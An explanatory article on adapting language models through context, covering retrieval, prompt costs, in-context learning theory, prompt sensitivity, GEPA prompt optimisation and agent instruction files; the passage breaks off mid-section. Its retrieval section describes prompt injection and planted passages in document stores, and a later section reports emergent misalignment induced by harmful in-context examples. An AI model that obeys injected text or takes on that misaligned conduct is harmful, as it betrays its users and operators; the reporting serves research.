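# Retrieval and prompting as ways to adapt a language model without training it: how they work, how reliable they are and what risks they add

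## Adapting a model without changing its weights

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given. Its behaviour depends on that text and on its weights, which are numbers set by training. Further training changes the weights. The alternative is to change only the text, by adding instructions, worked examples, notes kept from earlier sessions, or documents that software fetches when a question arrives. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) describes fetching documents as the default for companies whose model must answer questions about material its vendor never trained it on.

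Models handle text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. Anthropic estimates in *Pricing*, its price list for the Claude models, that an English token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, and that an average web page holds about 2,500 tokens. Given the tokens so far, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The model computes these probabilities using numbers called weights. GPT-3, described in Brown, Mann and colleagues' *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion of them.

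The context is all the text a model reads before it answers, and the user's question is often a small part of it. The system prompt comes before the question and contains standing instructions from the developer or operator of the product. The context also includes earlier turns of the conversation and descriptions of any tools the model can use, such as a web search. A model cannot run a tool itself, so it writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names the tool and gives its inputs. The software around the model, called the harness, recognises the format, runs the tool and appends the result to the context, and the model continues from the longer text. A model that works towards a goal through many rounds of tool calls is an agent.

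### Changing θ and changing c

In symbols, the model is a probability distribution p(y | c, x; θ): the probability of an answer y, given added context c and a query x, under weights θ. Since the answer comes out one token at a time, its probability is a product:

p(y | c, x; θ) = p(y₁ | c, x; θ) · p(y₂ | y₁, c, x; θ) · … · p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, c, x; θ)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer. Every factor contains c, so adding one sentence to c can change any token of the answer. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but includes the query in the context. It divides the context into instructions, outside knowledge, tool definitions, memory of earlier sessions, the current state of the user or the surroundings, and the request itself. Building a good context then becomes an optimisation problem. The developer looks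 for functions to fetch, filter and arrange these parts that maximise the expected quality of the answer within a limit on total length.

Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. It replaces the weights θ with new weights θ′, which the model then uses for every later query, whatever the context. Brown and colleagues report that it usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. Prompting leaves θ unchanged and changes only the context c, for a single call. Retrieval also changes only c, but software computes c from the query x and a document collection D, so that c = R(x, D), instead of a person writing it in advance. Editing the collection can therefore change the answers even if the weights, instructions and question stay the same.

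### Bringing out what the weights hold, and supplying what they lack

Added context can do two different jobs. One is elicitation, which means bringing out an ability or a fact that the weights already hold. In the classic example, from 2022, the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%, according to Mei and colleagues. The phrase contains no arithmetic, so the ability must already have been in the weights. Later models have shown smaller effects of the same kind. For example, GPT-4.1, from 2025, went from 26.7% to 43.3% on a competition mathematics test when its prompts led it through a structured sequence of reasoning operations.

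Examples can also draw out what a model already knows. Brown and colleagues asked GPT-3 trivia questions without giving it any documents. It answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several dozen. The examples were other questions with their answers, so they could add little beyond the form of the task. Brown and colleagues leave open whether a model given examples learns a task from them or recognises one it met in training.

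The other use is to give the model facts that its weights lack because they are private, too obscure or too recent. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system answered questions using passages from a copy of Wikipedia, dated either December 2016 or December 2018. They asked it about 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates. With the 2016 copy, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2018 copy, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders and 12% of the 2016 leaders. The weights were identical in all four runs. The results also show a risk, since the system followed the outdated copy about as readily as the current one.

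In practice, it is hard to separate supplying a fact from bringing out one the model already has. When the same researchers had their system write quiz clues about Hemingway, a retrieved passage mattered for the start of each book title but hardly at all for the rest. Once the generator had the opening words, it could finish "The Sun Also Rises" without any documents, so the passage had cued a title already stored in the weights. The distinction still matters when interpreting a low score. Rewording the question can't produce a fact the model lacks, but if the prompt merely failed to bring out a fact the model has, the score understates what the model can do.

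### What added text costs

Adapting a model through its context is cheap to start because nobody has to assemble a training set or pay for a training run. It also works on models whose weights the vendor keeps secret, since the customer only sends text. Deleting the text undoes the change at the next call, unless the system has saved a copy in its stored notes. The drawback is that it adds a charge to every query. Guruprakash and Krithika describe prompting as shifting the cost of specialisation from training to use.

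A company that adds 3,000 tokens (roughly 2,250 words) of instructions and reference material to each of 10,000 daily queries would send 30 million extra input tokens a day. OpenAI's November 2026 price list, *Flagship models*, gives a price of $2 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, so the added text would cost $60 a day, or $21,900 a year. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million, as does Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

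Prompt caching can greatly reduce these costs. A model computes intermediate results for each token as it processes a prompt. The provider can store the results for the start of the prompt and reuse them when a later prompt starts with the same tokens. Reused tokens cost a small fraction of the normal price.

| Model | Added text per day, no caching | Added text per day, read from the cache |
|---|---|---|
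| GPT-6.2 Sol | $60 | $3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $240 | $12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $240 | $6 |

The last column leaves out the fee for storing the text, which is small here. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for at least half an hour, which comes to 0.75 cents for 3,000 tokens on GPT-6.2 Sol. Even storing it again every half hour would add only 36 cents a day.

The saving depends on the text being the same each time. One changed token makes everything after it ineligible for caching, so fixed instructions at the start of the prompt cache well, but documents fetched for each question mostly do not. If half of the 3,000 tokens were fixed and half were fresh documents, the daily bill on GPT-6.2 Sol would be $31.50. If all of them were fresh, it would be $60 again, or $75 if the developer left on the automatic setting, which adds a charge for storing text that no later query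 will reuse. At OpenAI's separate rate of $10 per thousand web searches, one search per query would add $100 a day, more than the tokens cost in this example.

The repetition is worse for agents, because each step sends the whole context again. Suppose an agent on GPT-6.2 Sol starts with 10,000 tokens, makes 20 calls to the model and adds one average web page to the context between calls. It sends 675,000 input tokens in total, of which only 57,500 are new. The input costs $1.35 without caching and about 21 cents with ideal caching. *Silent and Costly* (2026), a study of caching errors in agent software, notes that frameworks for building agents are increasingly designed to maximise such reuse. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured caching at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over more than 500 sessions of web research, and found that the savings in cost and waiting time grew linearly with prompt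 length above the provider's minimum.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, has an upfront cost but adds no tokens to later requests. OpenAI charges $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1, so a modest job with three passes over 2,000 examples of 500 tokens each uses 3 million tokens and costs $75. The job would recover that cost in a day and a quarter if it replaced uncached context at $60 a day, or in 25 days if it replaced cached context at $3 a day. These figures leave out the price of running the fine-tuned model and the labour of writing 2,000 good examples, which could easily cost more than everything else. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 costs $3 per million input tokens, 50% more than the much newer GPT-6.2 Sol.

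*Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), which proposes a hybrid of retrieval and storing knowledge in weights, points out that knowledge compressed into weights can no longer be edited directly, so changing a fact means training or building something again. Retrieval keeps facts easy to update, but it makes answers slower and contexts longer, and it requires storage.

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers cannot start new jobs either. A fine-tuned model works only as long as its base model is available, so fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 will stop working when GPT-4.1 shuts down on 14 January. Fine-tuning is still available elsewhere. The software company Tessl lists managed services for Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude on cloud platforms, and anyone can tune a model whose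 weights are public. A common method for tuning these public models is low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, between a thousandth and a hundredth as many.

### From few-shot prompts to searching agents

According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the idea that one model could attempt many tasks without an update goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, but GPT-2 scored only 4% on a standard set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. In May 2020, Brown and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could pick up tasks from 10 to 100 examples in its context, now called few-shot prompting, within a limit of 2,048 tokens. The same month, Lewis and colleagues connected a much smaller model to 21 million Wikipedia passages and named the method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. They trained both the generator and the part that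 encodes queries; only swapping the document collection later required no training. *Context Engineering* (2026) traces how, by June 2025, practitioners such as Andrej Karpathy had begun to speak of "context engineering" instead of "prompt engineering", because the typed prompt had become one item among retrieved documents, tool outputs and conversation history. Recent Claude models accept a million tokens, nearly 500 times GPT-3's limit. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 as able to work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. The model scores 82.1% on a test of searching by agents, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor.

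### One stream of text

A model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, however many parts the context has. Lewis and colleagues concatenated the question and passage, and Mei and colleagues define assembling a modern context as formatting its parts and then concatenating them. *Context operations to architecture modelling output from large language models* (2026), a paper on engineering design, describes the same step at the level of code, where separate strings are joined in an order that matters and the result is sent to the model. OpenAI's prompts begin with hidden instructions from OpenAI, followed by tool definitions, the developer's instructions, and then the history of user messages, tool calls and tool results in sequence.

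The expression p(y | c, x; θ) has no term for who wrote each part of c, or for whether a sentence is an instruction or evidence. An imperative sentence in a fetched document therefore enters the same calculation as one in the system prompt. Markers in the text show where each part begins, and training can make a model give more weight to a developer's instructions than to a sentence on a web page. But the markers are themselves tokens, and the preference is a learned tendency, because the model has no separate channel for instructions.

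Anyone who can write into the stream can therefore influence the output. This includes the vendor, the developer and the user. Anthropic, for example, automatically adds a 286-token system prompt to requests that offer Claude Opus 5.5 a tool. A search tool adds everyone who publishes a web page, and a shared document store adds everyone who can save a file there. Lewis and colleagues considered it a strength of their system that people could rewrite its memory by editing the documents. Sharma (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describes attacks that exploit the same openness, in which planted passages triggered particular behaviours without any change to the underlying model. Prompt injection, which hides instructions in content that a model will read, also exploits it. An attacker has to reach the training process or the stored weights to change θ, but a page that turns up in a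 search may be enough to change c.

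## Instructions and examples in the prompt

Researchers have tried to explain how a model with fixed weights picks up a task from instructions and examples. They have studied what kind of inference the model's behaviour resembles, and they have switched off parts of the network to see how that behaviour changes.

### Guessing the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a model uses the examples in a prompt to infer a hidden task. Training documents tend to follow a pattern. A short biography, for example, goes from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word, a model has to work out from the words so far which pattern the document follows. GPT-3 uses the same ability when it continues the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

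Write t for the hidden task and leave out the fixed weights θ. The prediction is then an average over all the tasks the model could be facing:

p(y | c, x) = Σₜ p(y | c, x, t) · p(t | c, x)

By Bayes' rule, the weight p(t | c, x) is proportional to p(c, x | t) · p(t), which is how likely the prompt would be under task t, times how common t was in training. Comparing a wrong task t with the right one, t*, gives:

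p(t | c, x) / p(t* | c, x) = [p(t) / p(t*)] · exp(n · r), where r = (1/n) · log [p(c, x | t) / p(c, x | t*)]

Here n is the number of examples. If r approaches a negative number as n grows, the wrong task's share shrinks exponentially. For instance, if every example is half as likely under the wrong task as under the right one, ten examples cut the wrong task's relative weight by a factor of 1,024. Xie and colleagues (2021) proved that predictions become optimal as n grows, as long as the evidence each example gives about the task outweighs the noise from the joins between examples. The joins add noise because a real biography would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Longer examples help because they carry more evidence. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution exactly and that the right task was part of it.

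They also trained small models on artificial text generated from five hidden tasks. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The models failed to learn from examples when the training text contained only one task or when the prompt was built from a task outside the five. Brown and colleagues had left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from its examples or recognises one it already knows. On this account, it recognises a task it already knows.

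Models don't fit the Bayesian theory exactly, though. If the examples are independent draws from one task, their order should carry no information, yet reordering the same four examples changed the small models' accuracy by 10–40%. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested large models on a stricter requirement called the martingale property. A Bayesian learner's current forecast for a later item must equal the average of its updated forecasts over everything it expects to see next. The models violated this requirement, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. This rules out the exact version of the theory but is compatible with a looser version, in which examples roughly narrow down the possible tasks.

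### Heads that copy and heads that carry a task

The relevant parts of the network are attention heads, which select earlier tokens and pass information from them to the current one. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, which makes that token more likely to come next. This is enough to continue a repeated pattern. Other heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples and produce a compact numerical summary of the task, called a function vector. If researchers add that vector to the model's computation on a prompt with no examples, the model will perform the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that some of the heads with the largest effect in GPT-J were not induction heads, since they did not show the copying pattern on repeated random tokens.

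Researchers disagree about whether induction heads or function-vector heads matter more. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) blocked the copying pattern in 1% of the induction heads of Llama-3-8B, and performance fell about as much as when the heads were removed entirely. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argued that such results come from heads that act as both kinds. They disabled heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. When they removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, models above a billion weights lost little more accuracy than when they removed heads at random. Removing function-vector heads but sparing the top induction heads reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. Many heads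 changed from induction heads to function-vector heads during training, and none changed in the other direction.

Yin and Steinhardt have the stronger argument because they controlled for the overlap. A function vector also looks much like the inferred task t in the Bayesian account, but disabling heads can't show that they compute Bayesian weights. These experiments use short tasks with worked examples, such as giving a country's capital, so they don't show how a much larger model turns a paragraph of instructions into behaviour.

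### Facts read and facts trained in

Prompting and fine-tuning differ in cost and in what the model can do with the information it is given. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information both ways. One data set described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose the name from four options. With the whole data set in its context, the model was almost always right. After it was fine-tuned on the data set, its accuracy was near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It always preferred names it had seen at the end of a training sentence, and those belonged to other celebrities.

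The researchers then had a model read the training data and write out what followed from it, including the reversed statements. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences brought accuracy close to the in-context result.

A harder test used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of real ones. Putting the articles in the context still beat plain fine-tuning on reversals and syllogisms (if gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, then gruds are rony), but by less. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals here, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported the reversed statement. In the category-holdout test, the articles stated only one fact about a category, the larger category it belonged to, and the model had to infer the rest. Context helped very little. For the largest data sets, the researchers put only an eighth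 of the documents in the context, because longer contexts caused interference. That may have hurt most in the category-holdout test, since dropping a document could remove the only relevant fact.

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, a follow-up by Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), tests whether a fine-tuned model can close the gap by reasoning before it answers. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train it to recall and check those facts in writing. It then did about as well on syllogisms as a model with the whole data set in its context, but remained well behind on strict reversals, where no chain of other facts leads to the answer. In one successful attempt, the model went through the celebrities one at a time, recalling each description until one matched. This only works if the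 right name comes up and the model remembers its description correctly. Plain fine-tuning failed on the celebrity reversals even with 16 attempts, although this time the model wrote the name itself and had practised producing every name. The multiple-choice format therefore can't explain the original failure.

The written-out inferences were also less useful than they first looked. They gave no measurable benefit on a second data set that had no written-out inferences of its own.

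Fine-tuning works better than in-context learning when the model must learn a pattern spread over many examples. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught artificial grammars to 18 open models, using up to 1,024 sample strings. Fine-tuned models were generally better at telling grammatical strings from near misses in the same language. The two methods did equally well on languages that differed from the training one. In-context performance varied widely between models and changed with the tokens used as the grammar's alphabet, while fine-tuned performance was steady across models and alphabets.

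*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) offers a way to interpret such gaps. If all the examples fit in the context and the model retains them, the context holds everything that fine-tuning could have learned from. Any advantage for fine-tuning is then a lower bound on how much of that information the model fails to use.

Fine-tuning often weakens a model's ability to use examples in the prompt, so combining the two methods can also go wrong. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on prompts that contained examples. When the examples were random, the models later gained little even from one that closely matched the question. When the examples were always similar to the question, the models did worse on questions with no close match and became more prone to copying. Training with a mixture of random and similar examples avoided both problems.

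### Reasoning step by step

As *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) recounts, Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that examples with written-out reasoning improve answers to arithmetic and common-sense questions. Kojima and colleagues' phrase from the same year, "Let's think step by step", needs no examples. The technique works because written steps become part of the text that the model reads next. If s is a sequence of steps, then:

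p(y | c, x) = Σₛ p(s | c, x) · p(y | c, x, s)

The final answer depends on the steps before it, so a prompt that makes useful steps more likely also makes correct answers more likely. A refinement called self-consistency samples several sequences of steps and combines their answers. This approximates each answer's total probability across all possible sequences better than a single sample does.

Developers now train models to write such steps before answering, so asking for them in a prompt is mostly redundant. The steps still matter, because in Chaudhry and colleagues' experiment, versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash that received reinforcement learning but answered without reasoning did much worse on syllogisms. Prompts can still help a little. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that phrases such as "step-by-step explanation" were over-represented among the prompts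 that scored high and consistently on Alibaba's Qwen-plus. This correlation doesn't show how much the phrase adds to a reasoning model.

### Examples that change conduct

A prompt can also change how a model behaves towards people. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns bad behaviour in one narrow area starts to misbehave in unrelated ones. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning, and Afonin and colleagues later found that examples in the context can cause it without any change to the weights.

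*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of harmful text in the context depended on whether the context presented it as behaviour to continue. The study placed sets of eight harmful answers, such as reckless financial advice, in the context either as examples of the assistant's own replies or as documents to consult. It then asked 64 broad questions, many of them about unrelated matters such as wishes or philosophy. When the answers were presented as documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned responses less than 1% of the time. When the same text was presented as the assistant's replies, the rate was about 30 percentage points higher. The gap was just as large on the 35 questions furthest from money, physical risk, medicine and crime. Asking the model to continue in the same manner raised the rate sharply for both presentations.

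The effect depends heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 showed a gap of 11 to 13 points on the two topics reported for it, while several other frontier and open models showed no gap. A Claude model scored the answers, and human graders found that it missed some misaligned ones, so the reported rates are probably a little low.

Misbehaviour caused by a prompt may also differ from misbehaviour caused by fine-tuning. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared models fine-tuned on bad examples with models prompted to play an evil character. The fine-tuned models misbehaved less as questions became less similar to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from that data and harmfulness. The prompted models showed no such trend. A safety test that detects one kind of misbehaviour could therefore miss the other.

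### Wording, format and order

Small changes to a prompt can change the result even when the meaning stays the same. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only the formatting of prompts with examples and found that LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. The problem persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction training. How well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another, so testing every model with one fixed format can favour some of them by accident. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) summarises a later study with 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test instances, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

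Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, replied that much of this sensitivity to wording comes from crude scoring. Many benchmarks look for an answer in an exact form, or compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed options. A reworded prompt can lead a model to phrase a correct answer differently, and the scoring then counts it as wrong. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and had another model judge whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. With conventional scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

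The table shows their results for three multiple-choice tests. Rank agreement measures how similar the rankings of the same four open models are under two templates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the last column, human graders marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions per test.

| Test | Rank agreement, old scoring | Rank agreement, model as judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
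|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

Hua and colleagues are right that scoring inflated the older numbers, and the 76-point gap should not be used as an estimate for current models. But a good deal of the sensitivity in their own data remains unexplained. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the three, almost half the questions got a right answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. These changes can cancel out in an average over many questions, but they can still affect a user who asks one question once.

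Scoring can't explain some of the newer results either. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tests how far assertive wording pushes models towards a particular answer about African-language content. In one check in Twi, a Ghanaian language, rewording the prompt cut the number of times Qwen3-8B chose that answer from 34 out of 48 to 2. The scoring software could read every response, so the model's choices had changed. The sample and the model are both small, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

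*When Stability Fails* (2026) had models rank 20 genes from identical experimental data. For some models, two prompts with nearly the same meaning produced lists with little overlap, even though each prompt gave a stable list when repeated. Repeating a prompt, a common reliability check, would therefore have missed the problem. *Brittlebench* (2026) reworded existing benchmarks without changing their meaning and found that results still vary with wording in frontier models, across model sizes and reasoning settings, and that this variation can change how models rank against each other.

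Part of the explanation may be the template around a question. Liu and Chu (2026) found in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* that this template typically influences a model's raw output scores more than the question itself does.

More specific prompts seem to reduce how much a model's performance varies with wording. Xie and colleagues (2026) took 12,000 instructions, had a model write ten variants of each, and scored Qwen-plus's answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had less variation between variants, and each extra point of standard deviation went with an average about 1.1 points lower. The paper calls this a scaling law, which is too strong. Scores that average close to 100 have little room to vary, so the scale itself produces some of the relationship. Some variants also went beyond rewording by adding ambiguity or unrelated background. The practical test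 is more convincing, since adding technical terms and explicit directions to the prompts cut the variation by 40.7% on coding tasks without lowering the average score. Software can also search for better wording. Someone who tests a model with a single prompt can't tell how much of the score is due to the wording.

### Instructions spread over a conversation

People often explain what they want in pieces, and models handle this badly. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) simulated conversations with 15 models, revealing the requirements of a task over several messages instead of all at once. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. The best conversations were only somewhat worse than the single-message version, but the gap between the best and worst conversations grew a lot. The models tended to guess at missing details and attempt a full answer too early.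 That answer then became part of the context, and the models tended to build on it even after later messages contradicted it.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the diagnosis, attributing most of the loss to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret their words. It also points out that the simulated users never corrected a wrong assumption. Real users sometimes do, so the 39% figure is probably too high for attentive users. Having a second component rewrite the user's messages to make the intention explicit recovered much of the lost performance without changing the model's weights. A user can get some of the same benefit by starting again with all the requirements in a single message. Both experiments concern requests that arrive in pieces, which is a separate problem from a system prompt losing influence as a conversation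 grows.

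## Searching for better prompts and storing lessons as text

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's score, so developers have begun to use software to rewrite prompts. A prompt optimiser tries many versions of a prompt, scores each on example tasks and keeps the best, without changing the model's weights. Related methods save text between tasks, so that an agent starts a new task with project instructions, procedures or lessons from earlier tasks.

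### The search problem

Let m be whatever a scorer needs to mark an answer to the query x, such as the correct answer or a set of software tests. Let μ(y, m) be the score of answer y, from 0 to 1. The optimiser looks for the context with the highest expected score:

c* = arg max over c of E[μ(y, m)], where y is drawn from p(y | c, x; θ), using at most B runs

A run, or rollout, means answering one task with one candidate prompt and scoring the result. The limit B usually leaves out calls to the model that rewrites the prompts, so it understates the total compute used. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) counts those calls separately. The expectation covers every task the system might face, but the optimiser only has a sample of them.

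### How GEPA works

Most of the recent work on prompt optimisation compares itself with GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*. It starts with a pool containing one simple prompt, which it scores on a set of validation tasks. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the pool. If the system uses several prompts, pick one of them to revise.
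2. Run the parent on a small batch of training tasks. Save the reasoning, tool calls, scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Give a language model this record and the current prompt. The model diagnoses in words what went wrong and writes a new version.
4. Run the new version on the same small batch, and discard it if the average score has not risen.
5. Otherwise, score it on all the validation tasks and add it to the pool.

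When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best validation average.

The choice of parent matters a lot. Suppose prompt A solves 60 of 100 validation tasks and prompt B solves 50, including some that A fails. An optimiser that always revises the leader would never return to B, and would lose whatever wording helped B solve those tasks. GEPA keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one task, unless another prompt does at least as well on every task and better on some. It then picks a parent at random, favouring prompts that lead on more tasks. On four benchmarks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score from 48.8% to 61.3%, compared with 54.9% when always revising the leader.

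Step 5 uses most of the budget. The small batch is an unreliable filter because, as Chen and colleagues note, a prompt can beat its parent on that batch and still do no better on the full validation set. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) built a pool of 100 prompts using only the small-batch check, then tested 20 of them on the full validation set. The winning prompts beat the starting prompt by up to 11.2 percentage points.

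GEPA's prompts are often long and specific. In one system that searches for documents twice before answering, the original prompt for the second search was one line that named its inputs and output. GEPA's version explains that the first search often covers only one of the things the question is about, so the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. A developer can read and edit a lesson like this.

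### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO learns from one number per run, whereas GEPA's rewriting model receives text that can show why the run failed. The table gives the scores for Qwen3 8B, in percent.

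| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
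| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA scored 6 points higher than GRPO on average. On HotpotQA, the version shown scored 19 points higher, and a variant that merges good prompts scored 21 points higher. GRPO used 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA's budgets ranged from about 1,800 to 7,100. On IFBench, GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs, 35 times fewer than GRPO.

Nearly all of GEPA's average lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the system has to search in several steps. On the other four benchmarks, its lead averages less than a point, and GRPO wins clearly on AIME-2025. The comparison also covers only one small model, so it doesn't show that rewriting prompts can replace the much larger training runs behind frontier models. The researchers could compare GEPA only with other prompt optimisers on GPT-4.1 Mini, because that model's weights are secret. GEPA raised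 the average score there from 53.0% to 65.2%, while MIPROv2, an older method that searches over instructions and examples together, reached 58.7%.

### When the search finds something

Some of GEPA's gain comes from trying many prompts. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested a control with no diagnosis step. It shows a model a few random training examples, asks it for a prompt, and keeps the prompt if it scores better than the best so far. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the control matched GEPA's average over the same six benchmarks with 55% fewer runs, and cost $7.70 per benchmark instead of $11.34. But the comparison used only one random seed, and results varied by task. GEPA led by 6 points on HotpotQA, while the control did better on instruction following and privacy. The control was also weak on HoVer with a small budget, so Chen reported a longer search of about 7,000 runs for that benchmark.

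The search often finds nothing useful. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers on four tasks with Claude Haiku, three times each. In 49% of the runs, the optimised prompt scored below the original. But on one task all six optimisers improved the prompt, by up to 6.8 points, which suggests that the task matters more than the choice of optimiser.

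*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split with newer models. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GEPA added 5.6 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 7.6 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of DeepSeek's gain came from matching the answer key's format, for example by giving exact values instead of decimals. GEPA added nothing on HotpotQA, where a one-line prompt already scored about 82% and a carefully handwritten one did 2 points worse. This is compatible with Agrawal and colleagues' large gain on HotpotQA, because Giummarra and colleagues gave the models ten paragraphs that included the relevant ones, so GEPA had no search strategy to improve.

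Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, argue that a better prompt can fix misunderstandings about format or instructions, but can't supply knowledge that the weights lack or stop a length limit from cutting off an answer. Four kinds of optimiser brought no significant gain on the reasoning model Qwen3.8-flash. On 190 hard science questions, GEPA tried 28 rounds of revision and accepted none. The business tasks had only 20 test examples each, so the tests could have missed modest gains. With one search method, the score on a financial task fell from about 0.67 to 0.13 in several runs.

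On the same financial task, GEPA did improve GPT-6's score. Yang and Li report a gain of 0.14, although the scores they print differ by 0.19. They attribute about 0.035 of the gain to rules that GEPA had worked out from the scorer's feedback, such as a required form for summaries, so part of the improvement came from learning how answers were scored rather than how to do the task.

An optimiser's measured gain also depends on the starting prompt. *ESPO* (2026), which proposes a rival to GEPA, began with deliberately weak prompts, including one that biased a tweet classifier towards "negative". Adding worked examples left average accuracy at about 30%, while ESPO raised it to 75%. GEPA also raised accuracy, but by less than ESPO. A large gain may therefore only mean that the original prompt was bad. Results are even less predictable when several agents work together. In *MAS-PromptBench*,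 GEPA helped single agents on all five tasks, but its effect on teams ranged from large gains to severe drops.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects now include a file of instructions for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The harness adds it to the agent's context at the start of a session. A typical file has an overview of the code, commands for building and testing it, and style rules. More than 60,000 public repositories (project folders with their history of changes) contain one.

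Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had provided such a file, and added the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which come from popular projects that had no such file. They ran Claude Code, Qwen Code and two versions of Codex with no file, with a file the agent had generated from the repository and, where one existed, with the developers' file.

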